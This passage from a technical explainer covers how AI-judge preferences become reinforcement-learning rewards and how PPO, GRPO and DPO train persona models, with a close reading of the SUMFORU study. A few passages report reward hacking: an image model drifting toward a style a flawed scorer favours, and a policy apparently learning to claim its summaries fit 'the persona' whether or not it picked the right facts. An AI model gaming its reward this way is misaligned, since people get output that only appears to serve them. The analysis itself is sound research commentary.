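| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.27 |

A's reward, for example, is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.80. The six pairs take 12 judge calls.

Feng and Jiang may have done something close to this, but they give no formula for turning their judge's comparisons into scores. They trained with Tinker Cookbook, a toolkit from Thinking Machines. In the toolkit's documentation, the *rlhf example* rewards each answer by the fraction of comparisons it wins, and the *rlhf pipeline* compares every pair of answers in groups of four, in both orders. The grader in both is a model trained on human preferences, but a prompted judge could replace it.

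The average reward in a group is always 0.5, because the two win probabilities for each pair add up to one. The rewards therefore can't show whether the group as a whole is good or bad. For example, if the simulated depressed patient gives four replies that are all far too cheerful, the least cheerful still gets the highest reward. Training then moves the policy in the right direction, but the average reward is the same as it would be for four good replies.

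For the same reason, the average training reward would stay at 0.5 throughout training, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. Developers need a separate test, such as the win rate that Thinking Machines tracks in its tutorial, which typically rises from about 45% to about 70% in the first 40 training steps.

#### Rankings and tournaments

Some systems keep only the order of the answers. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models for open-ended tasks such as planning a trip by ranking the attempts in each group and spacing the rewards evenly from 1 to 0. The four lotion summaries would get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The reward gap between B and C, which the judge could barely separate, would be as large as the gap between A and B. Average win probabilities preserve more of the information in the judge's preferences, provided that its probabilities are meaningful.

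Comparing every pair in a group of N answers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *IRPM* (2026) identifies this growth as the main inefficiency of using pairwise judges in reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues used a knockout tournament to reduce the number of comparisons to 2N − 2. The policy first writes one attempt with no randomness, as an anchor. The judge compares every other attempt with the anchor to produce a provisional ranking. This ranking determines the seeds for a bracket that pairs the highest seed with the lowest, so two of the best attempts are less likely to meet in the first round. Attempts that last more rounds rank higher.

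They tested several formats on travel planning with groups of eight. The last column gives the rate at which the trained policy's plans beat a set of reference plans, according to two other AI judges:

| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |

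The policy's win rate before reinforcement learning was 16.4%, so even the format with the fewest comparisons helped considerably. The knockout gave almost the same result as all pairs with half the comparisons. But with groups of four, both need six comparisons, so a developer copying the Tinker recipe would gain nothing by switching.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) uses even fewer comparisons. It picks one answer at random from the group as the reference and compares the others with it. The rewards are coarse, since each answer is only judged better or worse than the reference, and they depend on which answer is picked. In the lotion example, the other three summaries would probably all win if D were the reference and probably all lose if A were. These chance effects average out over many groups. The reference comes from the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy improves. *Writing-Zero*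 applied the method to the base model Qwen3-32B-Base without supervised fine-tuning first.

*Think-RM* (2025) goes straight from comparisons to the signal that updates the policy. It puts a signed preference strength for each pair into a table, positive for the winner and negative for the loser, and adds up each answer's row. These totals are closely related to win rates. If a win probability of 0.8 counts as +0.6 and its reverse as −0.6, the lotion summaries get row totals of 1.8, 0, −0.4 and −1.4, which are six times the difference between each summary's average win probability and 0.5. The main novelty of *Think-RM* is that it assigns lower strengths to comparisons that take the judge a long chain of reasoning, on the grounds that long reasoning often indicates a close call. It also evaluates each pair only once, which halves the computation but leaves position bias uncorrected.

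### Scoring one answer at a time

Direct scoring gives up on comparisons. Lee and colleagues asked their judge to rate a summary from 1 to 10, where 1 was "awful" and 10 "perfect". They took the judge's probabilities for the ten scores, rescaled as for a soft label, and calculated the weighted average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the judge gives a lotion summary a 6 with probability 0.1, a 7 with 0.5, an 8 with 0.3 and a 9 with 0.1. The score is 0.6 + 3.5 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 7.4. Another summary gets a 6 with probability 0.2, a 7 with 0.6 and an 8 with 0.2, for a score of 7.0. The two would have tied at 7 if the judge had given only its most likely rating. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 7.4 becomes 0.42 and 7.0 becomes 0.33.

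This method is called direct-RLAIF. In the paper's human evaluations, it did at least as well as training a reward model on AI labels, even though the judge was no bigger than the policy. A persona version would add a description of the shopper to the prompt and ask how well the summary serves that shopper.

Single scores are a weak reward signal because they bunch together. Zhang and colleagues observed that as training proceeds, the policy's attempts become more alike and most of their scores fall in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When they scored the same attempts repeatedly, the judge's scores varied randomly by about as much as they differed between attempts. Many training algorithms then divide the rewards by their spread within the group, which magnifies the noise along with any real differences.

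A pairwise judge compares two answers directly, so it can detect differences too small to change the score either answer would get on its own. On a set of writing benchmarks, the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with tournaments averaged 80.3. A policy trained on single scores with an algorithm called GRPO averaged 73.6, and the model averaged 72.2 before reinforcement learning. On travel planning, the tournament policy won 41.8% of comparisons with the reference plans. The GRPO policy won 16.4%, no more than before training.

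The travel result probably overstates the benefit of comparing plans in pairs. The tournament judge also received the reasoning and tool use behind each plan, while the single-score judge received only the final answer. That extra information could explain part of the higher win rate.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, offers a cleaner comparison. When a model trained directly on the scores of a reward model called UnifiedReward, its images drifted towards a dark style that scored well. The researchers then converted the same scores into win rates within each group, counting a win whenever one image scored higher than another. The drift became much weaker. Since the reward model was no better than before, the change in the form of the reward must have reduced the drift.

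A likely reason is that win rates limit how much an answer can gain by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If three images score 6 and a fourth scores 9.9 by exploiting such a flaw, the fourth wins every comparison and gets a reward of 1, the same reward it would have received for scoring 6.1. The same may be true of text, though training would still reinforce a trick that wins every comparison by a small margin.

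Another response to bunching is to train a better scorer. *IRPM* has a judge score the preferred and rejected answers in each preference pair separately, several times each. It then trains the judge with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on comparing the two groups of scores. The trained judge needs only one call per answer.

### What each method costs and loses

The methods use the judge at different times, which affects the bill more than any detail of the formulas. A reward model needs the judge only while the developer collects labels. Win rates and direct scores need it for every new group of answers. For Feng and Jiang's 3,000 training prompts, with four answers per prompt and a single labelled pair per prompt for the reward model, the numbers of judge calls would be:

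| Method | One pass through the prompts | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, each pair in both orders | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Direct scoring | 12,000 | 96,000 |
| Win rates, all pairs in both orders | 36,000 | 288,000 |

Feng and Jiang made one pass, and Lee and colleagues made eight. The reward model still has to score every answer, but it can be small. Lee and colleagues note that using a reward model makes an even larger judge affordable, because the developer pays for the judge only once. For a short run like Feng and Jiang's, paying more for win rates may be easier than training another model.

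#### Staleness

A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those examples and the scores become less reliable, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. The early lotion summaries might mention the leak in the middle, while later ones might open with a stern warning and say little else. A reward model trained only on the milder summaries has to extrapolate to the stern ones, and may well always give higher scores for more warning.

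The usual fix is to collect labels on the new answers and retrain the reward model periodically, which is slow. Direct scoring and win rates avoid the problem because the judge was never trained on the policy's early answers, though it can still be wrong about unusual text.

However, Lambert reports that judges that write out a verdict tend to do worse than ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Even a stale reward model might still beat a mediocre prompted judge, at least early in training.

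#### Cycles

Some sets of preferences don't fit any ranking. Suppose the judge prefers summary X to Y because it covers durability better, Y to Z because it is clearer, and Z to X because it is more tactful, each with probability 0.7. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* warns that human preferences can be circular like this when the choices are complex, and that reward models reduce many qualities to one number.

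No set of rewards can fit the cycle, since X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 0.5 for each pair. Win rates also give each summary (0.7 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.5, but only if all three are in the group. X gets 0.7 if the policy writes only X and Y, and 0.3 if it writes only X and Z, so it can be rewarded in one batch and penalised in the next. A trained reward model would at least give X the same score each time.

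Direct scoring can't produce a cycle, because the judge never compares the answers. The judge has to weigh durability, clarity and tact within a single rating, and the developer can't see how it does so. Pairwise comparisons can also produce cycles by accident. If a judge always prefers the first of two similar answers and sees each pair only once, then showing it X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X will create a cycle. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this.

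#### Absolute quality

Only direct scoring has a fixed standard. If the judge is consistent, 3 out of 10 means roughly the same thing for every prompt. Win rates clearly lack such a standard. A Bradley–Terry reward model lacks one too, though its scores can look absolute, because its labels compare only answers to the same prompt. Nothing ties the scores for one shopper to those for another. The model could give the lotion summaries 5.4 and 5, but give −2.6 and −3 to two summaries for someone else that are just as good.

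Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but can affect PPO. Two reward models that represent exactly the same preferences can therefore lead to different policies. PPO has to learn the usual reward for each prompt before it can identify good answers. They propose an algorithm that uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

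Training may ignore the absolute level of a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so four summaries scoring 2, 3, 4 and 5 have the same effect as four scoring 6, 7, 8 and 9. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that with groups of two, the update depends only on which answer scored higher. A developer who uses direct scoring partly to detect poor answers should therefore record the raw scores.

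With win rates, a developer can restore a fixed standard by having the judge also compare each answer with a reference that doesn't change, such as a summary from the SFT model. For a group of four, this adds eight judge calls to the original 12. If the policy's summaries still beat the reference only half the time after a thousand updates, training has not improved them by the judge's measure, regardless of the rewards within each group.

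## How PPO trains the model on that reward

The reward covers a whole answer, but a language model writes one token at a time. RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* treats each token as a separate action and the prompt and the text so far as the situation, with the reward arriving when the answer is complete. PPO has to convert that one number into a change in the probability of every token.

### One update, step by step

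Suppose the policy can write only three summaries of the lotion reviews for the durability-minded shopper. A strict summary has a reward of 0.8, an ordinary one 0.5 and a vague one 0.2. The policy writes them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so its average reward is 0.5.

The policy first writes a batch of answers, and the software records the probability the policy gave each token it chose. Wu and colleagues explain that PPO assigns the whole reward to the last token. Earlier tokens receive only the KL penalty described below. Lambert notes that RLHF normally does not discount later rewards, so the final reward counts in full even for the first token.

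PPO then estimates the advantage, which is how much better the answer was than expected. The expected reward comes from a value function, another copy of the language model that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. Before the first token, the best prediction is the average reward, 0.5. If the policy writes the strict summary, the advantage of its first token is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. If it writes the vague summary, the advantage is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

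The prediction changes as the policy writes the summary. After "The bottle leaked within a week", the value function might predict 0.7, which leaves later tokens an advantage of only 0.1, so most of the credit goes to the opening words. Measuring each token against the final reward is noisy because a word gets credit for everything that follows it. A developer can instead measure how much the prediction changes from one token to the next, but this works only if the predictions are good. PPO usually combines the two approaches through a method called generalized advantage estimation. It also updates the value function on each batch to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

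The software now adjusts the policy's weights to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Lambert says that developers commonly make one to four adjustments per batch. After the first one, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers, so PPO keeps track of a ratio for each token:

ρ = new probability / probability when the policy wrote the token

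For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Thinking Machines' *PPO*, a documentation page for the toolkit that Feng and Jiang used, gives a default ε of 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the probability of the token "leaked" was 0.20 when the policy wrote it and is now 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. The table also shows what happens if the probability has instead fallen to 0.14:

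| Ratio | Advantage | ρA | Clipped version | PPO uses | Next adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +0.3 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | no push |
| 1.3 | −0.3 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.39 | pushes probability down |
| 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | pushes probability up |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.24 | no push |

In the top row, raising the probability from 0.26 to 0.30 would leave the objective at 0.36, so this token no longer pushes the weights toward a higher probability. In the second row, the token has become more likely although its advantage is negative. This can happen because the same weights produce every answer, so an update that helped one summary may have raised the probability of the wrong token in another. Clipping would remove the gradient that corrects this mistake, so PPO takes the smaller number, −0.39, and keeps pushing the probability down.

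If the developer makes only one adjustment per batch, every ratio is still 1 when the software computes it, so clipping does nothing. With several adjustments, clipping limits only how much the policy changes within each batch, because the next batch starts again from a ratio of 1. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of eight batches goes from 0.20 to 0.20 × 1.2⁸ ≈ 0.86.

### The KL penalty and what it allows

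The KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the original SFT model, while the clipped ratio limits its change from the recent version that generated the batch. Patel (2025) points out this difference in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*.

In practice, the software subtracts a charge from the reward at each token:

charge = β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the SFT model)

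The developer chooses β. At β = 0.1, a token that has gone from 0.20 to 0.86 costs 0.15, but one that has gone from 0.001 to 0.86 costs 0.68, most of the strict summary's reward. This makes it expensive to favour text that the SFT model considered very unlikely. Some charges are negative, because a token that has become less likely earns a small refund. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the charges add up to β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The full objective is therefore:

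maximise E[r] − β × KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

Here E[r] is the policy's average reward.

This objective has an exact solution. At the best policy, the reward minus the charge must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards that answer would improve the total. Solving for the probabilities gives:

best probability of an answer = (SFT probability × e^(r/β)) / Z

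Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three summaries, the solution depends heavily on β:

| Summary | Reward | SFT model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 20% | 27% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 60% | 59% | 13% | 0.01% |
| Vague | 0.2 | 20% | 15% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

At β = 0.1, the reward minus the charge comes to 0.65 for all three.

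β works like a price for moving away from the SFT model. At β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward is enough to pay for making an answer e ≈ 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. At β = 0.01, an extra 0.01 is enough. Each further step of the same size multiplies the odds by 2.7 again, so a difference of 0.05, which hardly matters at β = 1, multiplies them by about 150 at β = 0.01.

With a Bradley–Terry reward model, the reward gap between two answers is the log-odds of the judge's preference, so at β = 1 the policy's odds of writing one answer over the other are multiplied by the judge's odds. A label of 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. At β = 0.1, the same label multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a label of 0.75 multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. With a small β, even a weak preference from the judge can produce a policy that almost always writes the same kind of answer.

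Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the solution, because the normalizing term Z cancels it. PPO's sensitivity to such shifts therefore comes from its optimization procedure.

In practice, training usually stops well before reaching the solution. Feng and Jiang used a batch size of 16. If each batch held 16 pairs, one pass over their 3,000 training pairs would take fewer than 200 batches. Their learning rate was a twentieth of the one they used for SFT, and they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of changing the whole model. Choices like these can keep a policy near its starting point even with a weak KL penalty or none. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved towards training on tasks with checkable answers, but a persona judge is much easier to fool than an arithmetic checker.

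### One policy, many personas

The persona enters PPO only as part of the prompt. *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba paper on role-playing dialogue, defines the policy as a probability distribution over replies, given the conversation so far and a character profile. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a single policy plays every character in a scene except the user, and only the profile in the prompt distinguishes the characters.

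The solution above applies to each persona separately, so the same strict summary can become more likely when the prompt describes the buyer who cares about durability and less likely when it describes the traveller who wants something cheap. But all personas share one set of weights, so training on one shopper can help or hurt the answers for another.

The expected reward has to depend on the persona as well. Suppose summaries for the shopper usually score 0.8 and replies from the simulated patient usually score 0.4. If PPO compared both with the overall average of 0.6, a poor summary scoring 0.7 would have a positive advantage, while an unusually good patient reply scoring 0.5 would have a negative one. A value function can learn the difference because its input includes the prompt. *Character-R1* (2026), another role-playing paper, instead normalises rewards separately for each character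 because their distributions differ.

#### Styles the starting model rarely writes

A policy can receive rewards only for answers it generates. Suppose that an SFT model with the usual cheerful manner gives the patient a flat, tired reply once in 10,000 attempts. If the developer samples 16 replies per prompt, as Ye and colleagues did, such a reply appears about once in every 625 prompts, so the judge will seldom score one, even if it would score it highly.

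The KL penalty adds to the difficulty. Suppose the flat reply's reward is 0.5 higher than that of any other reply. At β = 0.1, the best policy makes the flat reply about 148 times as likely relative to the rest, but that brings it to only 1.5% of replies. At β = 0.05, it reaches 69%. Lowering β would therefore work, but it would also amplify every other difference in reward, including the judge's mistakes.

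A better remedy is to make the style common before PPO starts. Feng and Jiang began with SFT on persona data, as did Abdulhai and colleagues. Sampling with more randomness, as Feng and Jiang did, helps with uncommon styles but does little for a style the SFT model almost never produces, since a tired reply, for example, needs several unlikely words in a row.

### Rewards for each turn of a conversation

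A simulated patient has to stay in character for a whole session, unlike a shopping summary, which is a single response. Abdulhai and colleagues treat each line the patient speaks as an action and the conversation so far as the state. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, plays the therapist. The two models hold complete conversations, the judge gives each of the patient's lines a reward from 0 to 1, and PPO uses those rewards to update the patient model.

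Suppose the patient speaks three lines. The first two are in character, but in the third the patient announces that everything is fine now, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Standard PPO without discounting credits each line with its own reward plus all later ones, which gives totals of 2, 1 and 0. An acceptable second line that agreed too eagerly with the therapist would lose credit if such lines tend to lead to a sudden cure. A single reward for the whole conversation would give PPO much less information about where the conversation went wrong.

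This adds noise, because the total for an early line depends on many later lines and on what the therapist happens to ask. The value function removes part of this noise by predicting how many good lines are still to come.

Abdulhai and colleagues considered three ways to score a line:

- Prompt-to-line consistency checks the line against the persona description.
- Line-to-line consistency checks it against each of the patient's earlier lines and keeps the worst result.
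- Q&A consistency checks whether answers to questions about the patient, inferred from the conversation, still match the persona.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained on prompt-to-line consistency, which agreed well with human ratings and took less computation than line-to-line consistency. For 30 lines, it needs 30 judgements instead of 435. Line-to-line consistency also rose in long conversations with untrained models while consistency with the persona fell. They suspect that once a model has left its persona, its out-of-character lines agree with one another. For example, a simulated patient who recovers in the first minute and stays cheerful for an hour would pass most line-to-line checks.

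### REINFORCE, GRPO and DPO

#### REINFORCE

REINFORCE multiplies each token's log-probability by its advantage and adjusts the weights to increase the total. Unlike PPO, it uses no probability ratio or clipping. Lee and colleagues chose it over PPO for their AI-labelled rewards as "simpler yet still effective", though they still needed a second network because they used a value model as the baseline. Omitting clipping makes little difference for a developer who makes only one adjustment per batch, because PPO's clipping would have no effect in that case.

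#### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value function. To calculate a response's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward, instead of the value function's prediction, from the response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. For example, the four summaries with win rates of 0.80, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.27 have an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so their advantages are about +1.56, 0, −0.36 and −1.20. Every token in a summary gets the same advantage. If the best summary contains a clumsy phrase, GRPO makes that phrase more likely along with the rest of the summary, until training on other groups lowers its probability.

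Patel describes GRPO as PPO with a different advantage function. Standard GRPO also applies the KL penalty separately from the reward. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* cites work that finds this mathematically inconsistent, and the company's toolkit instead lets users include the penalty in the reward.

GRPO, which has no value function, suits pairwise judges particularly well. Win rates within a group always average 0.5, so a value function would have nothing to learn about which prompts are easy. A value function could still help divide credit among tokens, but Lambert says researchers have not settled how best to train one from a language model. Omitting it also leaves one fewer large model to keep in memory.

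#### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training. As Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403* explains, it relies on the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives:

r = β × ln(policy probability / SFT probability) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward model:

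loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π₁ / s₁) − ln(π₂ / s₂)])

Answer 1 is the preferred answer, π is an answer's probability under the policy, and s is its probability under the SFT model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. At β = 0.1, the value in Thinking Machines' example command, the bracket is ln 4 = 1.39 and the predicted probability that answer 1 is preferred is only 53%, so the loss keeps raising the probability of answer 1 relative to the other.

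DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run than PPO, but it normally learns from a fixed set of pairs. If the policy develops a new fault, such as making the patient sigh in every line, DPO won't correct it unless the developer collects new pairs. Wu and colleagues also tested an online version, in which the policy writes new pairs and a reward model labels them. This version could reach higher rewards than PPO, but it moved further from the SFT model for the same gain in reward.

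### What recent persona training uses

Persona projects from 2025 and 2026 mostly use PPO or GRPO. *Character-R1* uses GRPO, and *CRPO* (2026) adapts it to role-play by separating the task reward from the style reward. PERSA, which learned a professor's way of commenting on code, uses PPO. Ye and colleagues keep GRPO's loss but change the reward by having a 72-billion-parameter judge score all 16 replies in a group together. This improved agreement with human judgements by about 20% over scoring them separately.

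| Project | Algorithm | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | PPO with a value function | Judge scores each line |
| Feng and Jiang | PPO, details unclear | Judge compares summaries |
| Ranjan and colleagues (PERSA) | PPO | Reward model trained on preferences |
| Ye and colleagues | GRPO's loss | Judge scores a whole group together |
| *Character-R1* | GRPO | Automatic checks, such as overlap with a reference reply |
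| *CRPO* | GRPO variant | Separate task and style rewards |

Feng and Jiang say they use PPO, but their list of settings includes no value function, clip range or KL coefficient. The main reinforcement learning scripts in their toolkit subtract the group's average reward, as GRPO does. Their method may therefore have been much closer to GRPO than the name "PPO" suggests, so their results are weak evidence that PPO's value function in particular is useful.

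Abdulhai and colleagues trained a value function, which makes sense for multi-turn dialogue. GRPO needs several answers to the same prompt, but two conversations with the same patient have different histories after the first exchange. Alternatives would therefore have to be sampled separately at each line, and 16 alternatives for each of 30 lines is 480 lines per conversation. A value function can estimate the advantage from a single conversation. It also did not use most of the compute. PPO training took about ten hours on H200 chips, with two chips running the 70-billion-parameter judge and at least one more running the policy, the value function and everything else.

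## Persona-training experiments and their results

Feng and Jiang's shopping summarizer, SUMFORU, uses every part of the method described so far, so its results are the most direct evidence on whether a model can learn a persona from a larger model's preferences.

### SUMFORU: summaries for a particular shopper

Feng and Jiang started from a public collection of about 635,000 Amazon reviews. They kept shoppers with at least three past reviews and products with at least 20, then matched shoppers with products they had reviewed. Qwen3-30B wrote a persona for each shopper from their past reviews. The policy received 15 to 50 reviews of the product, all posted before the shopper's own. Each of ten product categories supplied 300 training pairs and 100 test pairs, for totals of 3,000 and 1,000.

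Feng and Jiang discarded reviews of more than three stars if nobody had marked them as helpful, but kept low-rated reviews without helpful votes. The policy's input was therefore more negative than the reviews a shopper would find on the product page, which probably affected the summaries.

The experiments compared four versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model: the base model, the base model with a tuned instruction prompt, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the SFT model after reinforcement learning. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the example summaries for SFT. It had access to information that the small model never received, apparently the shopper's own review of the product, so the examples could partly reflect what the shopper really thought.

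The large model then acted as judge during RL. How its comparisons became rewards remains unclear, since the paper gives no formula.

#### Scores that need no judge

Each summary comes with a suitability score from 1 to 10, which Feng and Jiang compared with a "true" score. They do not explain where the true score comes from, but it is most likely the shopper's own star rating converted to the 10-point scale.

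| Version | Average error | Rank correlation | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.24 | 0.42 | 70.1% |
| Tuned prompt | 1.25 | 0.45 | 68.9% |
| SFT | 1.11 | 0.56 | 77.2% |
| RL | 1.08 | 0.56 | 76.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from SFT, which accounts for 0.123 of the 0.158 reduction in error and 0.135 of the 0.140 rise in rank correlation. RL slightly reduced the share of scores within one point of the true score. If the true score does come from the shopper's rating, training on the judge's preferences hardly improved the model's predictions of what the shopper would think of the product.

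Feng and Jiang also measured how closely the summaries resemble other texts, using BERTScore, which compares word meanings as a language model represents them. The four versions differ by about 0.01 or 0.02 on each of these measures. Feng and Jiang conclude that such scores are too shallow to detect persona fit and that they need a language model to judge it.

#### What the two judges found

The judges were Qwen3-235B, which had also supplied the rewards, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that had no part in the training. They compared summaries in pairs on whether the suitability score matches the text, whether the reviews support the summary (grounding), and whether the summary reflects the persona's priorities.

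| Version | Persona, Qwen | Persona, gpt-oss | Grounding, Qwen | Grounding, gpt-oss | Overall, Qwen | Overall, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.235 | 0.497 | 0.331 | 0.361 | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Tuned prompt | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.709 | 0.466 | 0.489 | 0.439 |
| SFT | 0.551 | 0.452 | 0.531 | 0.532 | 0.507 | 0.490 |
| RL | 0.892 | 0.620 | 0.429 | 0.642 | 0.668 | 0.630 |

The four scores in each column add up to 2, apart from rounding, as expected if each score is a version's average win rate against the other three. The scores are therefore relative, so 0.892 does not mean that 89% of the summaries fit their persona, and one version's score can fall just because another version improved.

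RL scores 0.341 higher than SFT on persona fit with Qwen as the judge, and 0.168 higher, about half as much, with gpt-oss. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the two persona columns implies that Qwen would prefer the RL summary to the SFT summary about 82% of the time and gpt-oss about 62%, where 50% would mean no difference. The second judge therefore confirms RL's advantage but finds it much smaller.

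The large gain under Qwen is the least surprising result in the table, because Qwen also supplied the reward during training. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 407*, a training example for the toolkit that Feng and Jiang used, the same preference model supplies the reward and measures the trained policy's win rate, which reaches about 93% by step 60 and levels off around 98% after 200 steps. Feng and Jiang acknowledge this problem and call it a "circular dependency".

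The smaller gain under gpt-oss could come from random judging errors, so it doesn't by itself prove that the policy exploited Qwen's quirks. Frequent random errors pull every win rate towards 0.5, and most of the gpt-oss scores are closer to 0.5 than Qwen's. But random errors can't explain why the two judges rank the base and SFT models in opposite orders. On persona fit, Qwen scores SFT well above the base model, 0.551 to 0.235, while gpt-oss scores it slightly below, 0.452 to 0.497. Qwen wrote the summaries that the SFT model learned to imitate, so it influenced the policy before RL began, and a bias towards its own kind of writing may explain part of the disagreement.

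The grounding results are harder to interpret because the two judges disagree. Qwen scores RL at 0.429, below SFT at 0.531 and well below the tuned prompt at 0.709, while gpt-oss scores RL highest. Feng and Jiang conclude that RL improves factual grounding beyond what SFT or prompt tuning can achieve, but only gpt-oss's scores support this.

Qwen's low score deserves some weight because Qwen was the judge most likely to favour the RL summaries. The reward was meant to measure how well a summary reflects the persona's values, so a policy could increase its reward by stressing whatever the persona cares about, including complaints that few reviewers made. Qwen may also be a poor judge of grounding. Feng and Jiang could settle the matter by having people check each statement in a sample of summaries against the reviews, which requires much less guesswork than judging persona fit.

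Changing the judge does not always matter this much. *MemRole* (2026), a paper on role-playing agents with long memories, rescores the same outputs with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its 32-billion-parameter model leads a rival, HER-RL, by 11.4, 11.4 and 13.1 points respectively. Its 8-billion-parameter model trails HER-RL by 0.1 points under GPT-5.5 but leads by 0.7 and 1.8 under the other two, so the choice of judge changed the ranking only where the gap was small. SUMFORU's overall result for RL also holds across judges, since both put it clearly ahead, but its grounding result does not.

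#### Three annotators and ten cases

Feng and Jiang also asked three people to rank the four summaries for ten products, one from each category, by usefulness and helpfulness. The annotators read the persona and the reviews before ranking.

| | Base | Tuned prompt | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first places | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

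The annotators agreed well, with a Kendall's W of 0.787, where 1 would mean identical rankings. RL ranked first 80% of the time and had an average rank of 1.2, so it nearly always came second when it did not win. No language model took part in these rankings, which makes them the paper's best evidence that the policy learned something people value from the judge's preferences.

The study is still very small. Three people ranked the same summaries, so their rankings are not independent, and the sample is closer to ten than to thirty. If RL won eight cases out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Even the low end is above the 25% expected by chance, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

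The annotators then rated their top-ranked summary from 1 to 5. The RL summaries averaged 4.88 for persona fit, 4.92 for help with the decision and 4.79 for factual trustworthiness. These averages are consistent with 24 ratings but not with 30. Since 24 is 80% of 30, the ratings evidently cover only the rankings that RL won, so the trustworthiness rating can't resolve the disagreement about grounding.

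The annotators also judged usefulness for a shopper described in a sentence or two, not for themselves. Usefulness includes clarity and detail as well as fit with that shopper. A stronger test would show real shoppers two summaries before a purchase and later ask which one had described the product better.

#### The summary of a wig

One example shows how the policy's writing changed. The persona is a customer who wants a wig that looks realistic, allows different styles and hides its construction. Of the 20 reviews, nine give five stars and eleven give three or fewer. The base model praises the wig and rates it 9 out of 10. The rating is 8 with the tuned prompt, 6 with SFT and 4 with RL.

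Feng and Jiang regard the last rating as the most reasonable. The base model's summary does omit serious complaints, including visible tracks and almost no parting space. But the filter that removed some positive reviews favours a stern summary, and the example does not include the customer's own opinion of the wig.

The RL summary also says that the flaws "directly conflict with the persona's need for customization". A shopper would find it odd to be called "the persona", but the phrase spells out the connection for a judge that has the persona in its prompt. A policy that learns to say its summaries fit the persona would earn reward whether or not it had chosen the right facts. One example can't show how common such wording is, although the summaries' similarity to the persona text rose slightly during RL, from 0.824 to 0.835.

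#### New kinds of product

The trained model also did better than the base model on video games, art supplies and industrial products, which were not among its ten training categories. Its average error was 1.05 to 1.16, against 1.13 to 1.36 for the base model, and its persona scores were 0.61 to 0.64, against 0.44 to 0.46. But Feng and Jiang did not report the SFT model's results on these new categories, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge's preferences and how much from imitating the larger model's summaries.

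Among the ten original categories, RL did worse on CDs than on handmade goods. Feng and Jiang suggest that ratings of handmade products vary more, which gives RL more to learn from. This is plausible, but the two categories were picked for their contrasting results, and comparing them can't rule out many other explanations.

### Simulated partners, students and patients

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a 70-billion-parameter one as the judge. The judge scored single lines instead of comparing pairs, so the results are evidence for AI feedback in persona training, but not for pairwise preferences in particular.

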